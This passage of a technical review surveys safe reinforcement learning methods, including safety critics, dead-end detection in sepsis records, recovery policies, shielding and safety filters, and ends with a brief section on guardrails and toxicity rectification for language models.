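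| Longest time to failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.014 |
| 40 steps | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.0002 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.006 | almost 0 |

If the network's estimates are typically off by 0.05, a dead end with a value of 0.38 is easy to detect, but one with a value of 0.014 is not. A threshold below 0.014 would block many safe actions because of estimation errors, and a higher one would let the agent into some dead ends. For the car 41 m from the wall, lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.8 reduces the risk value of holding speed from 0.17 to 0.0004, so the threshold of 0.1 permits the fatal action.

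A discount factor closer to 1 makes dead ends easier to recognise, but a failure then has to affect the estimates for many more earlier states. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. This is reasonable if a robot falls soon after a misstep, but it makes the critic myopic if failures come late.

The critic also combines probability and delay in one number. With γ = 0.95, a value of 0.38 may mean that a crash is certain in 19 steps or that there is a 38% chance of crashing now. When the dynamics are random, safe states no longer have a value of exactly zero, so a very low threshold may leave the agent with no permitted action. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not cover this case. In one comparison, they set the threshold at 0.7. With γ = 0.95, this threshold would block an action that makes failure certain only if the failure were at most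 six steps away.

### The current policy or the best possible one

A critic's estimate also depends on which policy acts after the first step. Suppose the gentle braker is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s. If it keeps braking at 3 m/s², it crashes after 34 steps, so a critic for this policy gives the state a value of 0.17 with γ = 0.95. Full braking would stop the car with 10 m to spare, so a critic for the best policy gives the same state a value of 0.

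With a threshold of 0.1, the critic for the current policy blocks every action, including full braking, because its estimates are based on gentle braking afterwards. If the agent then takes the action with the lowest estimated probability of failure at every step, it keeps braking fully and stops safely, although the critic predicted a crash. The critic ranked the actions correctly but intervened too early.

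Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of critic to a learner driver who has driven off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. The learner then avoids them and never gets the experience that would correct this belief. Zhang and colleagues prove that a critic for the best recovery policy permits every policy that a critic for the task policy permits, and possibly more. However, the recovery critic is only useful if the policy in control can carry out the recovery it assumes. If the critic approves a state because full braking would save the car, but the policy in control only brakes gently, the car crashes.

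Srinivasan and colleagues judge each action on the assumption that the agent's risky actions will be blocked from then on. If they instead trained the critic on all past experience, a careful action could look dangerous because an early, random policy did something reckless afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues train their critic and recovery policy on two million recorded transitions before the agent starts its task. Half of these come from random actions, because a trained agent's failures tend to resemble one another. They keep only the last 100 transitions before each violation. The critic learns from recorded actions by expectile regression, but the recovery policy may choose actions that are not in the data, since an unknown action is better than one that is certain to fail.

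Their comparison used Safety Gym tasks in which any violation ended the episode. Recovery RL, the method they modify, judges actions by the task policy, while theirs, DEA-RRL, judges them by the recovery policy. In each pair of figures below, the one for Recovery RL comes first:

| Task | Return | Test episodes with a violation | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 / 20.8 | 0% / 1.8% | 92 / 86 |
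| PointGoal | 1.2 / 14.1 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 408 / 236 |
| CarGoal | 1.8 / 15.4 | 4.3% / 9.1% | 1,006 / 786 |
| DoggoGoal | 7.0 / 7.0 | 22% / 4.8% | 546 / 706 |

The new critic greatly increased the return on three of the four tasks, which supports the argument that a critic for the task policy is too cautious. The violation rate fell on two tasks and rose on the other two, so the evidence on safety is mixed. The totals for violations during training leave out those in the recorded data, which came from agents that ignored safety.

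### Dead ends without a discount

Leaving out the discount also keeps a late failure visible. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Mehdi Fatemi and others, 2019) proposed this for agents that explore by trial and error. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to recorded data. Besides dead ends, from which a bad ending is certain, it defines rescue states, from which a good ending is reachable with certainty.

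Two decision problems share the same states, actions and dynamics, and both use γ = 1. In the first, the only reward is −1 for reaching a bad ending, and Q_D is the best achievable return. In the second, the only reward is +1 for reaching a good ending, and Q_R is the best achievable return. Then −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad ending after taking action a in state s, and Q_R(s,a) is the highest possible probability of a good one.

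A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every action, however many steps pass before the bad ending. A dead end leads only to other dead ends or to a bad ending, so an algorithm can learn its value without knowing how to act well elsewhere. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that a threshold on Q_D separates all actions that are certain to lead to dead ends or bad endings from all others. The threshold doesn't depend on how long the dead ends last, but it may be very close to −1 if a state offers only a slim chance of escape.

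If every run eventually ends well or badly, the highest probability of a good ending is one minus the lowest probability of a bad one, so knowing either gives the other. Training a separate network to estimate each can still help reveal errors. If one network estimates a 90% risk of a bad ending for an action and the other estimates a 60% chance of a good one, at least one is wrong.

From Q_D, Fatemi and colleagues derive a cap on how often a policy may take an action:

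$$\pi(a\mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the highest probability of avoiding a bad ending after that action. If an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, the policy may take it at most 20% of the time, and the policy may never take an action that always leads to one. Unlike a fixed threshold, this cap lets an exploring agent sometimes try actions that may turn out well.

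However, the cap does not make a policy safe. Suppose the agent has a harmless alternative but takes the action with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end as often as the cap permits. It then enters a dead end with probability 0.16 at that step, and with probability 0.83 over ten such steps. If a state has only two actions and each leads to a dead end with probability 0.6, both caps are 0.4. No policy can satisfy both, because the probabilities of the two actions must sum to 1.

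### Looking for dead ends in hospital records

Fatemi and colleagues applied the theory to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection whose treatment can do harm. They used records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Of the 19,611 patients, 1,881 died. The records contain 44 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour steps. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

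One network summarised each patient's history as a state, and two more estimated Q_D and Q_R from it. Each training batch of 64 steps contained two extra final steps from patients who had died, so that deaths appeared regularly in training. To judge a state, the researchers took the median value over the 25 treatments instead of the highest, because the highest value could easily be an estimation error for a treatment rarely given in that state. They flagged a state red if its median was below −0.25 for Q_D or below 0.75 for Q_R, and yellow at looser thresholds. They chose these thresholds to limit both missed deaths and false alarms.

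They evaluated the networks on 2,942 other patients, of whom 282 died. The flags became much more common as death approached:

- The method identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.
- At 24 hours before death, it judged more than 12% of the treatments given to these patients to be harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.
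- A red flag lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of the patients who died and for 0.5% of the survivors.

The early warnings therefore covered few of the deaths. Even a low false-positive rate matters, because there were more than nine survivors for each death. If the rates apply to the whole test group, the 48-hour warnings correspond to about eight patients who died and five who survived. The red flags of more than eight hours are more convincing, because they correspond to about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived.

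The researchers also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, starting 24 hours before each patient's first flag. The two groups had similar estimated values and organ failure scores before the flag, but diverged afterwards. The estimates began to drop four to eight hours before the flag, and the networks rated several available treatments as safer than those the doctors gave. This suggests that some of the deaths were avoidable, if the networks were right about what those other treatments would have done.

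This evidence doesn't prove that flagged patients could not have been saved. A red flag at −0.25 means an estimated 25% risk of death under a typical treatment, whereas in a dead end death is certain under every treatment. Some flagged patients survived, so at least some flagged states were not dead ends.

Better thresholds would not solve the problem, because the records show only what happened under the treatments doctors chose. A patient who died might have lived with a combination of treatments that nobody tried. Even if all 20 patients given a certain treatment in a certain state had died, the data would still be compatible with a 10% chance of survival. Doctors also tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients, so a treatment may look harmful because of who receives it, especially if the records omit part of what the doctors saw.

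The definition of death adds another difficulty. Fatemi and colleagues treated the last record before an expected death as the point of death, though the patient may die hours or days later. Their definition includes patients who asked to stop treatment or whose life support was disconnected, so a state may look inescapable because care ended. They warn that clinicians should not read the flags as exact dead ends or use them to withhold treatment, and they had not yet tested the method at another hospital.

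### Telling the policy how far away failure is

A critic usually produces one number and blocks actions that score above a threshold. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the policy more detailed information and lets it choose the action. A network called the steps-to-cost model estimates the probability that the next violation comes after one step, two steps and so on, up to a safety horizon. The algorithm groups these steps into bins and includes the probabilities in the policy's description of the state. The policy can then distinguish a 38% chance of crashing now from a certain crash in 19 steps.

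After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps to the next violation, or with the horizon if there was none. It trains on data from several past policies, so the estimates cover more states and change less abruptly than those for the current policy alone. When used with a method that learns only from fresh data, it gradually discards the oldest runs.

The method is meant to correct an agent's excessive caution after early failures. In a small grid world surrounded by water, a standard agent learned low values for all states and moved back and forth near its starting point. An agent that also received the distance to the nearest water explored further and learned to reach the goal. In the main experiments, the steps-to-cost model had to learn the distances itself. These are the results for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), averaged over five training runs:

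| Measure | CPO | CPO with safety representation |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Turning a pen, drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic, success rate | 9% | 47% |
| Driving in traffic, total training cost | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal, return | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| PointGoal, cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |

Three other algorithms also improved on all of these measures when given the representation, though some gains were small and results varied widely between runs. When Mani and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single probability of failure under the current policy, CPO did not improve, probably because CPO's cost estimate already contained that information.

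The representation works poorly when failures come late. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The agent cannot avoid failure once it enters, but the model predicts a low risk at the entrance because the failure is many steps away. They consider such cases untypical of robots, but that depends on the robot's speed and how often it makes a decision. Like the fear radius of Lipton and colleagues, the safety horizon must be longer than the time to failure. A longer horizon helps only if the model can also learn to predict failures that far ahead.

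### Learning a long-term constraint and its uncertainty

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use more prior knowledge. They assume that the robot's equations of motion are approximately known and that a function k(s) measures the size of each violation. What the robot has to learn is which states lead to violations later. Its feasibility value is

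$$V_F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \max(k(s_t),0)\right],$$

which is zero only if the policy never violates the constraint from s. Unlike the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, it continues to count after the first violation, so it also rewards a quick return to safety.

A state with a low average cost can still have a small chance of a large violation. The D-ATACOM method therefore learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the future cost and limits its conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. If the cost is normally distributed, the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is about μ + 1.75σ. A state with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 then scores 0.63, which is worse than a state with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which scores 0.49.

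Costs from rare failures, however, do not follow a bell curve. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of a cost of 10 and a 99% chance of a cost of 0. The average of the worst 1% of outcomes is 10, but the bell-curve formula gives about 2.8. Günster and colleagues also tested a more flexible description of the distribution, which could in principle represent such cases.

D-ATACOM converts each action that the policy proposes into one that keeps the estimated risk within a limit. It does this using the equations of motion and how the learned risk changes with the state. The limit has to be positive because the network's risk estimates are always positive. The algorithm raises the limit when the measured cost of an episode is below a chosen budget, and lowers it when the cost is above the budget. Like the fear model, D-ATACOM keeps unsafe transitions in a separate buffer.

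The main results cover 25 training runs for each of three simulated tasks. In a task where a cart has to move a pole without tipping it over, D-ATACOM learned fastest of the safe methods and had few violations. In another, where a mobile robot had to avoid a second robot with a moving arm, D-ATACOM clearly had the best safety and task performance and was the only method that learned to move out of the way. Günster and colleagues attribute this mostly to its use of the equations of motion, so the result is weaker evidence about the learned risk estimate.

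The third task, air hockey with a robot arm, tests long-term safety more directly. The researchers also ran the original ATACOM method with two hand-written constraints. The robot was safe with the constraint that accounted for future motion, but with the other it violated the limits about as much as an agent trained without any constraint. D-ATACOM, which had to learn its constraint, came close to the safe version, but it learned more slowly than other methods and hit the puck more cautiously near the edge of the table.

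The robot still has to enter unsafe states to learn where they are, which makes training on real hardware difficult. Günster and colleagues also state that the method cannot yet handle more complex tasks, such as air hockey with a seven-jointed arm.

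## Simulated futures and separate recovery policies

A safety critic learns to predict delayed failures from failures that have actually happened. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions can instead learn to avoid crashes by simulating them, but only if it simulates far enough ahead. A designer can also train a separate policy solely to return the agent to safety, and let it take over when the main policy is about to do something dangerous. This helps only if the recovery policy takes over early enough and succeeds in making the agent safe again.

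### Collisions in a learned simulator

Thomas and colleagues developed an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode in the real environment and store the data.
2. Train several neural networks on all stored data to predict the next state and reward.
3. Pick stored states at random and simulate the policy for H steps from each of them.
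4. Train the policy and its value function on batches that are 90% simulated and 10% real, with a penalty for every violation.

The designer specifies the failure states, so the algorithm can recognise a simulated collision even if no real one has occurred.

The method assumes an upper limit H* on the time to failure, which is 40 steps for the braking car at 20 m/s. With a large enough penalty, every action that leads into an unrecoverable state then has a lower value than every safe action, much as in *Safe Value Functions*.

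A simulation shorter than H* steps may end before the failure. Suppose H is 10 and the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s. After ten simulated steps of full braking, the car is 12.5 m from the wall and moving at 15 m/s. The simulation contains no violation, although a collision is certain. Short simulations can still work if the stored data include states close to the wall, because the value function passes the penalty back from each state to the one before. But an agent that has always stopped well short of the wall has no such data, so a single simulation has to run from the last safe state to the collision. Thomas and colleagues say H should ideally exceed H*, which is usually unknown.

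Longer simulations are less accurate because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so failures further in the future are predicted less reliably. Suppose the learned model puts the car's maximum braking at 5.1 m/s² instead of 5. The predicted position is off by 5 cm after 10 steps, 20 cm after 20 and 80 cm after 40. A car that starts to brake 39.5 m from the wall stops just in time in the simulation but hits the wall in reality. A neural network's errors can be much larger, since they tend to grow once the simulation enters states unlike the training data.

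To allow for model error, the theory assumes a model that predicts a set of possible next states, which always includes the true one. The algorithm values each action by the worst state in the set, so it never overestimates the action's true value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, staying safe forever is worth at least 0, and the penalty makes every fatal action worth less than 0. Any action with a pessimistic value of 0 or more must therefore be safe. Far from the training data, the sets may be so large that no action passes this test. In practice, using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore, so Thomas and colleagues averaged over their networks instead, a version the proof does not cover.

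The experiments used four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. Three had to avoid falling, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. With H = 10, SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than four methods without a dynamics model, with a fraction of their violations. It also had fewer violations than the same algorithm without the penalty.

These experiments are several years old, and the four other methods were very short-sighted. Their critics multiplied the risk of failure by 0.5 or 0.6 for each step of delay. For the one-legged Hopper, the factor was 0.6 and the threshold for blocking an action was 0.3, so the critic would have allowed an action that made a fall certain three steps later (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Thomas and colleagues tuned this factor but tried no value above 0.7. The comparison with the penalty-free version is more informative, and suggests that the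 penalty works, but not that ten steps are enough when failures come late.

### A task policy, a recovery policy and a switch

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy only minimises the risk that a safety critic estimates. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
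2. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes it.
3. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.
4. The algorithm stores the result and updates both policies and the critic.

Before the agent starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers produced these by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, the method performed much worse without this pretraining. The experiments used 20,000 recorded transitions for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

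The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the agent took. The task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with the reward and next state that followed. If the task policy proposes to hold the car's speed and the recovery policy brakes, the task policy's data pair holding speed with the car slowing down. Holding speed would not itself slow the car, but proposing it in that state does lead to braking. Without relabelling the action in this way, the task policy would not learn what its proposals lead to and might keep making them. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

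To compare methods, they divided the number of successes during training by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. On six simulated tasks with ten runs each, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The competitors were an agent without constraints and five safe methods:

- a fixed penalty for violations
- an ordinary Lagrangian method that limits the critic's estimate
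- the same method with a filter that rejects risky actions, from Srinivasan and colleagues
- a Lagrangian method whose multiplier shrinks during training
- a method that subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward

All of them used SAC as the base algorithm, and the last four also used the same pretrained critic. The gain over those four therefore comes from how Recovery RL uses the critic.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested Recovery RL on a real surgical robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. They compared it with the unconstrained agent and the ordinary Lagrangian method, using three runs per method. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times higher than the next best.

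The ratio can exaggerate small differences when violations are rare. An agent with 299 successes scores 100 if it has 2 violations and 50 if it has 5. However, Recovery RL also did well on the separate counts, generally with fewer violations than the other methods and a similar number of successes.

In the two block-lifting tasks, Recovery RL clearly beat the other methods only when its recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics, and a recovery policy without such a model did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

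In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the critic had predicted the danger and the robot could have asked a human for help. But a human can only help if the agent is still in a recoverable state. If the critic hands over the braking car 30 m from the wall, a human driver could not stop it in time either. Their counts do not show whether the recovery policy failed in states where escape was possible or took over when it was already too late.

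### Requiring a way back to safety

A filter can avoid late handovers by checking, before each action, that the agent could still return to safety afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* does this for systems with unknown dynamics. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a known safe set, which the system never leaves while that controller is running. For the car, this set could be all states where it is stopped in front of the wall.

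The agent learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state as a bell curve. The curve is wider where data are scarce. At each step:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The Gaussian processes predict the next state and its uncertainty.
3. From that predicted state, the algorithm simulates the backup controller for N steps. For each step it calculates an ellipsoid, a region that should contain the true state with high probability.
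4. The shield checks that every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states and that the last one lies within the known safe set.
5. If both checks succeed, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller chooses the action.

A short simulation makes the shield too restrictive, because the shield requires a return to safety within N steps. In SMBPO, which checks for a failure within H steps, a short simulation may instead miss the failure. If the shield's backup controller brakes fully and N = 20, it can stop the car in time only from 10 m/s or less, so the shield never lets the car go faster, even with a kilometre of clear road. With N = 40, the limit rises to 20 m/s. Computation grows roughly in proportion to N, and beyond some point a larger N no longer makes the shield less restrictive.

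The choice of N does not affect the safety proof. The proof shows that, at every step, the backup controller can return the system to the known safe set with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where ε_t is the tolerance for that step. A proposed action that passes the checks preserves this property. If an action fails them, the backup controller continues a return that the shield has already verified. Over T steps, the probability of a violation is then at most

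$$\varepsilon = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\varepsilon_t.$$

With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and an episode of 1,000 steps, this guarantees a safe episode with a probability of about 90%. To guarantee 99.9%, the designer would need a tolerance of 1 in a million. The guarantee has four main assumptions:

- The system starts in the known safe set, and the backup controller keeps it there despite any disturbance.
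- Similar states and actions lead to similar next states.
- The uncertainty that the Gaussian processes report covers their actual errors. This has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and so the whole guarantee holds only with that probability.
- The distribution of future states stays close to a bell curve throughout the simulation.

The third assumption fails early in training, when the models have little data, and some violations occurred then. The algorithm also sizes the ellipsoids as if the system had to respect only one limit at one step. With several limits and N steps, the probability of breaking at least one limit can exceed ε_t, so the real guarantee may be weaker than the stated one.

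At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any of the ten tasks, with five runs each. The table compares its return with those of CPO and DMPS, an earlier shielding method. DMPS also had no violations, but it received the exact dynamics and faced no random disturbances.

| Task | Shielded agent, return | DMPS, return | CPO, return | CPO, probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
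| Balancing a pole at a set speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Driving up a mountain | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Avoiding an obstacle (second version) | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

The shield reduced reward little or not at all on most tasks, but it reduced it a lot in the first, Hopper, where it overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot's return of 1,000 came entirely from the bonus for staying upright. The known safe set was too small for hopping, because the backup controller could only stabilise the robot near one upright pose. A shield of this kind can only certify states from which its own backup controller can recover, and for legged robots these may be far fewer than the states from which some other policy could recover.

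### When the recovery policy fails

A recovery policy has to act in the states that are hardest to control. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a recovery policy succeeds on three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. When a robot's height or tilt leaves a permitted region around its upright pose, a fixed recovery policy takes over until the robot is back inside. The region grows during training.

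When the recovery policy started in states that a trained policy had driven the robot into, it succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases on HalfCheetah and Go1, but in only 70% to 91% on Ant. These figures come from one representative run per robot. At a 91% success rate, ten independent interventions carry a 61% risk of at least one fall, and at 70% the risk is 97%.

On Ant, agents that relied on this recovery policy fell more often during training than a standard PPO agent without one, which fell about 37,600 times. An agent that used the recovery policy with Recovery RL's relabelling fell about 52,000 times, and one that also received a penalty of 1 at recovery steps fell about 55,200 times. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the agent keeps returning to dangerous states, the recovery policy keeps failing there, and the agent never learns to stay away.

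This comparison tests a modified version of Recovery RL. The modified version switches whenever the robot leaves the permitted region, whose size the designer sets in advance for each stage of training, whereas the original uses a learned critic to decide when to switch. The original also builds on SAC, which can learn from other policies' actions, while the modified version uses PPO, which assumes that its own policy produced the data. The result shows that relabelling works badly in PPO when recovery is unreliable.

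### Learning only from the policy's own choices

If a recovery policy controls the robot for 20 steps and the robot then falls, ordinary PPO penalizes the main policy for 20 actions it did not choose. Importance sampling cannot correct this if the recovery policy is deterministic, because a deterministic policy has no probability density to divide by.

SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update but keeps their consequences. Its gradient is

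$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \mathbf 1_{s_t\in R}\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right)G\right],$$

where R is the permitted region, π the main policy, G the discounted return of the whole episode, and J the expected return when the two policies work together. To see why this is exact, write the probability of an episode as a product of one factor for each transition and each choice of action. Training changes only the factors for the main policy's own choices, so the others drop out of the gradient.

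Suppose a robot leans too far at step 50, the recovery policy takes over at step 51, and the robot falls at step 70. The update ignores the recovery policy's actions but still makes the lean less likely. This helps with one of the problems that delay causes. In the earlier example of a car that brakes too late, most learning methods penalize 20 steps of correct braking. If a recovery policy does that braking, the masked gradient does not penalize it.

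The proof covers this gradient but not the full algorithm, which uses PPO's usual approximations. SafeExplorer also calculates the value of a recovery from its outcome. If the robot returns to the permitted region after k steps, the value is γ^k times the estimated value of the state where the main policy resumes. If it falls, the value is the discounted penalty for the fall. This increased the return on HalfCheetah, though the gain varied a lot between sets of runs.

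A policy that never learns from the recovery steps doesn't learn how to recover. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore train the main policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. This imitation mattered most on Ant, where all ten training runs with it reached a return of 2,250. Each version without it reached that return in at most two of ten runs.

The table shows the average number of falls over ten training runs, with the return on Ant in the last column:

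| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Return, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than standard PPO on the three robots. These ratios leave out the falls that occurred while training the recovery policies. When Daneshmand and colleagues counted all of those falls against a single training run, the reductions shrank to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8. The reduction is larger if several training runs share the same recovery policy.

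SafeExplorer was clearly safer than the constrained methods only on Go1, where CPO averaged 0.96 falls per episode despite a limit of 0.05. On Ant, CPO fell about as often as SafeExplorer but earned less than half as much return. On HalfCheetah, both constrained methods rarely fell.

The imitation term cannot make up for a very poor recovery policy. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as standard PPO and prevented the agent from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before using it in training. All their tests were in simulation.

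### Training inside a perfect filter

Filters that block safe actions can reduce reward, as the shield did in Hopper. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter that blocks only unsafe actions does not limit what an agent can eventually achieve. Researchers have often assumed that any filter does. The paper was presented at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

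Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without risk of failure. An action is safe if every state that may follow it lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ replaces the proposed action a in state s as follows:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \text{ is safe},\\ \text{some safe action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The filter becomes part of the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward and next state that result from φ(s,a). The theorem guarantees that the agent never leaves Ω*, even during training, and that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment. It also guarantees that the best return in the filtered environment equals the best return that any perfectly safe policy can achieve without the filter.

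The first part holds because the agent only ever takes safe actions, and the second because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. For the third, a policy that chooses only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so the best return in the filtered environment is at least that of the best safe policy. It is also no higher, because any policy run through the filter behaves like a safe policy. The filter can substitute any safe action, because the agent can learn to propose the best one itself.

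Recovery RL's relabelling follows the same logic by crediting the proposed action with whatever the combined system did. But the convergence result requires a fixed filter, and Recovery RL's filter changes during training because its critic does. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that theory for such changing environments is still lacking.

The theorem also requires the agent to start in Ω*. On the icy road, where every action carries a tiny risk of a crash, this set is empty and the theorem does not apply. It does not cover filters stricter than necessary either. If the shield limits the car to 10 m/s because N is only 20, the best filtered policy drives at 10 m/s. To build a perfect filter, the designer needs to know exactly which states are recoverable.

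Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which a small car had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars. Both filters used a pretrained fallback policy and a pretrained reachability value. One filter judged each action by the learned value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely.

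The filter with simulation had no violations in any of its five training runs per task. The filter that relied on the learned value had some violations because the value was inaccurate in places, but it had fewer than CPO or an agent whose episodes ended at each violation. Agents trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final return of both alternatives. On the circle task, the filter with simulation also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent less time on actions that led into the wall.

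These results agree with the theorem, but the conditions were favourable. The walls and pillars stayed in the same places, and the agent could use the simulator to check every action. A stationary car is also obviously safe, while a walking robot or an aircraft cannot simply stop.

### The policy without its filter

The theorem guarantees safety only for the policy and the filter together. Suppose the braking car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and full braking is the only safe action. The filter then makes the car brake whether the policy proposes to brake or to accelerate. Both proposals earn the same return, so training does not favor braking. An optimal policy may therefore propose full speed in every state. It performs as well as any safe policy can while the filter is running, but hits the wall at 20 m/s if the filter is removed.

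A filter can leave the learned policy completely myopic. The agent never experiences the violations it would need to learn which actions to avoid, and it never practises recovery because the filter always handles it. If a sensor fault disables the filter, the policy has to act alone in states it has never learned to handle.

The Gaussian process experiments show that this happens in practice. At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield. Training discouraged violations to some extent, since each simulated run ended at the first violation and earned no further reward. But these runs were fairly short, so they may have ended before some failures occurred.

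SafeExplorer's main policy depends less on a recovery policy. It earns no reward while the recovery policy is in control, which gives it an incentive to stay in the permitted region, and it also learns to imitate successful recoveries. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched the recovery policy off after training on Ant, the main policy earned an average return of 3,124 and fell 90 times during the evaluation. The next best version of their method fell 460 times, and standard PPO fell 939 times.

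On Go1, the main policy received less reward alone than with the recovery policy, which was still active in about 5% of steps at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the system. They also prove a bound on how much removing it can change the return, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if the main policy alone would spend less than 1% of its time outside the permitted region.

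A test with the filter on cannot show whether the underlying policy is myopic, so an evaluator also has to test the policy with the filter off, preferably in a simulator.

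## Refusal and recovery in language-model agents

When a safety filter rejects an action, it has to supply another, because a system such as a moving car cannot simply do nothing. Guardrails for language models usually classify each request or output and block the unacceptable ones, without supplying an alternative. This works when the harm is in the text itself, such as instructions for a bomb. But a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can also be used to build an agent that clicks buttons, runs commands or gives advice over many steps. *DreamGuard* (2026) points out that most guardrails for agents still react to each request or output in this way and miss risks that emerge across those steps.

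Suppose an online shopping cart holds five items at $20 and five at $9, the user's budget is $50, and an agent can remove at most five items before the order goes through. If it removes the five expensive items, the total is $45. If it removes a $9 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $56, which is over budget. A guardrail that checks one step at a time allows that removal because it lowers the bill and breaks no rule. If the agent then refuses to continue, the order goes through at $136.

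### Capping the probability of a token

Rectification, a method for reducing toxic text, brought dead-end theory to language models in 2023. It treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and a finished text counts as a failure if a classifier labels it toxic. True dead ends are rare before the first insult, because a writer can nearly always finish the sentence harmlessly. Rectification therefore uses β-dead-ends, partial texts from which a toxic ending follows with probability at least β.

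A small network estimates the probability of a toxic ending after each token, without discounting. As in the work of Fatemi and colleagues, a token's probability can be no higher than its estimated chance of a clean ending. A threshold ε makes this cap stricter and removes any token whose chance of a clean ending is below ε. Fatemi and colleagues assumed that the best possible choices would follow, but with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, a network's best-case estimate of the probability of a toxic ending would almost always be close to zero. Rectification instead bases its estimate on how the text usually continues, which makes the cap stricter than necessary.

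Given toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an 83.2% probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Rectification with ε = 0.4 reduced this to 18.5%. A network trained on text from GPT-2 XL also worked on the much larger GPT-3. On about 1,200 especially provocative prompts, it reduced one measure of toxicity from 53.8% to 4.9% with ε = 0.3. At the same setting, GPT-2 XL became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The conditions were favourable because each continuation was at most 20 tokens long and a classifier could judge every one.

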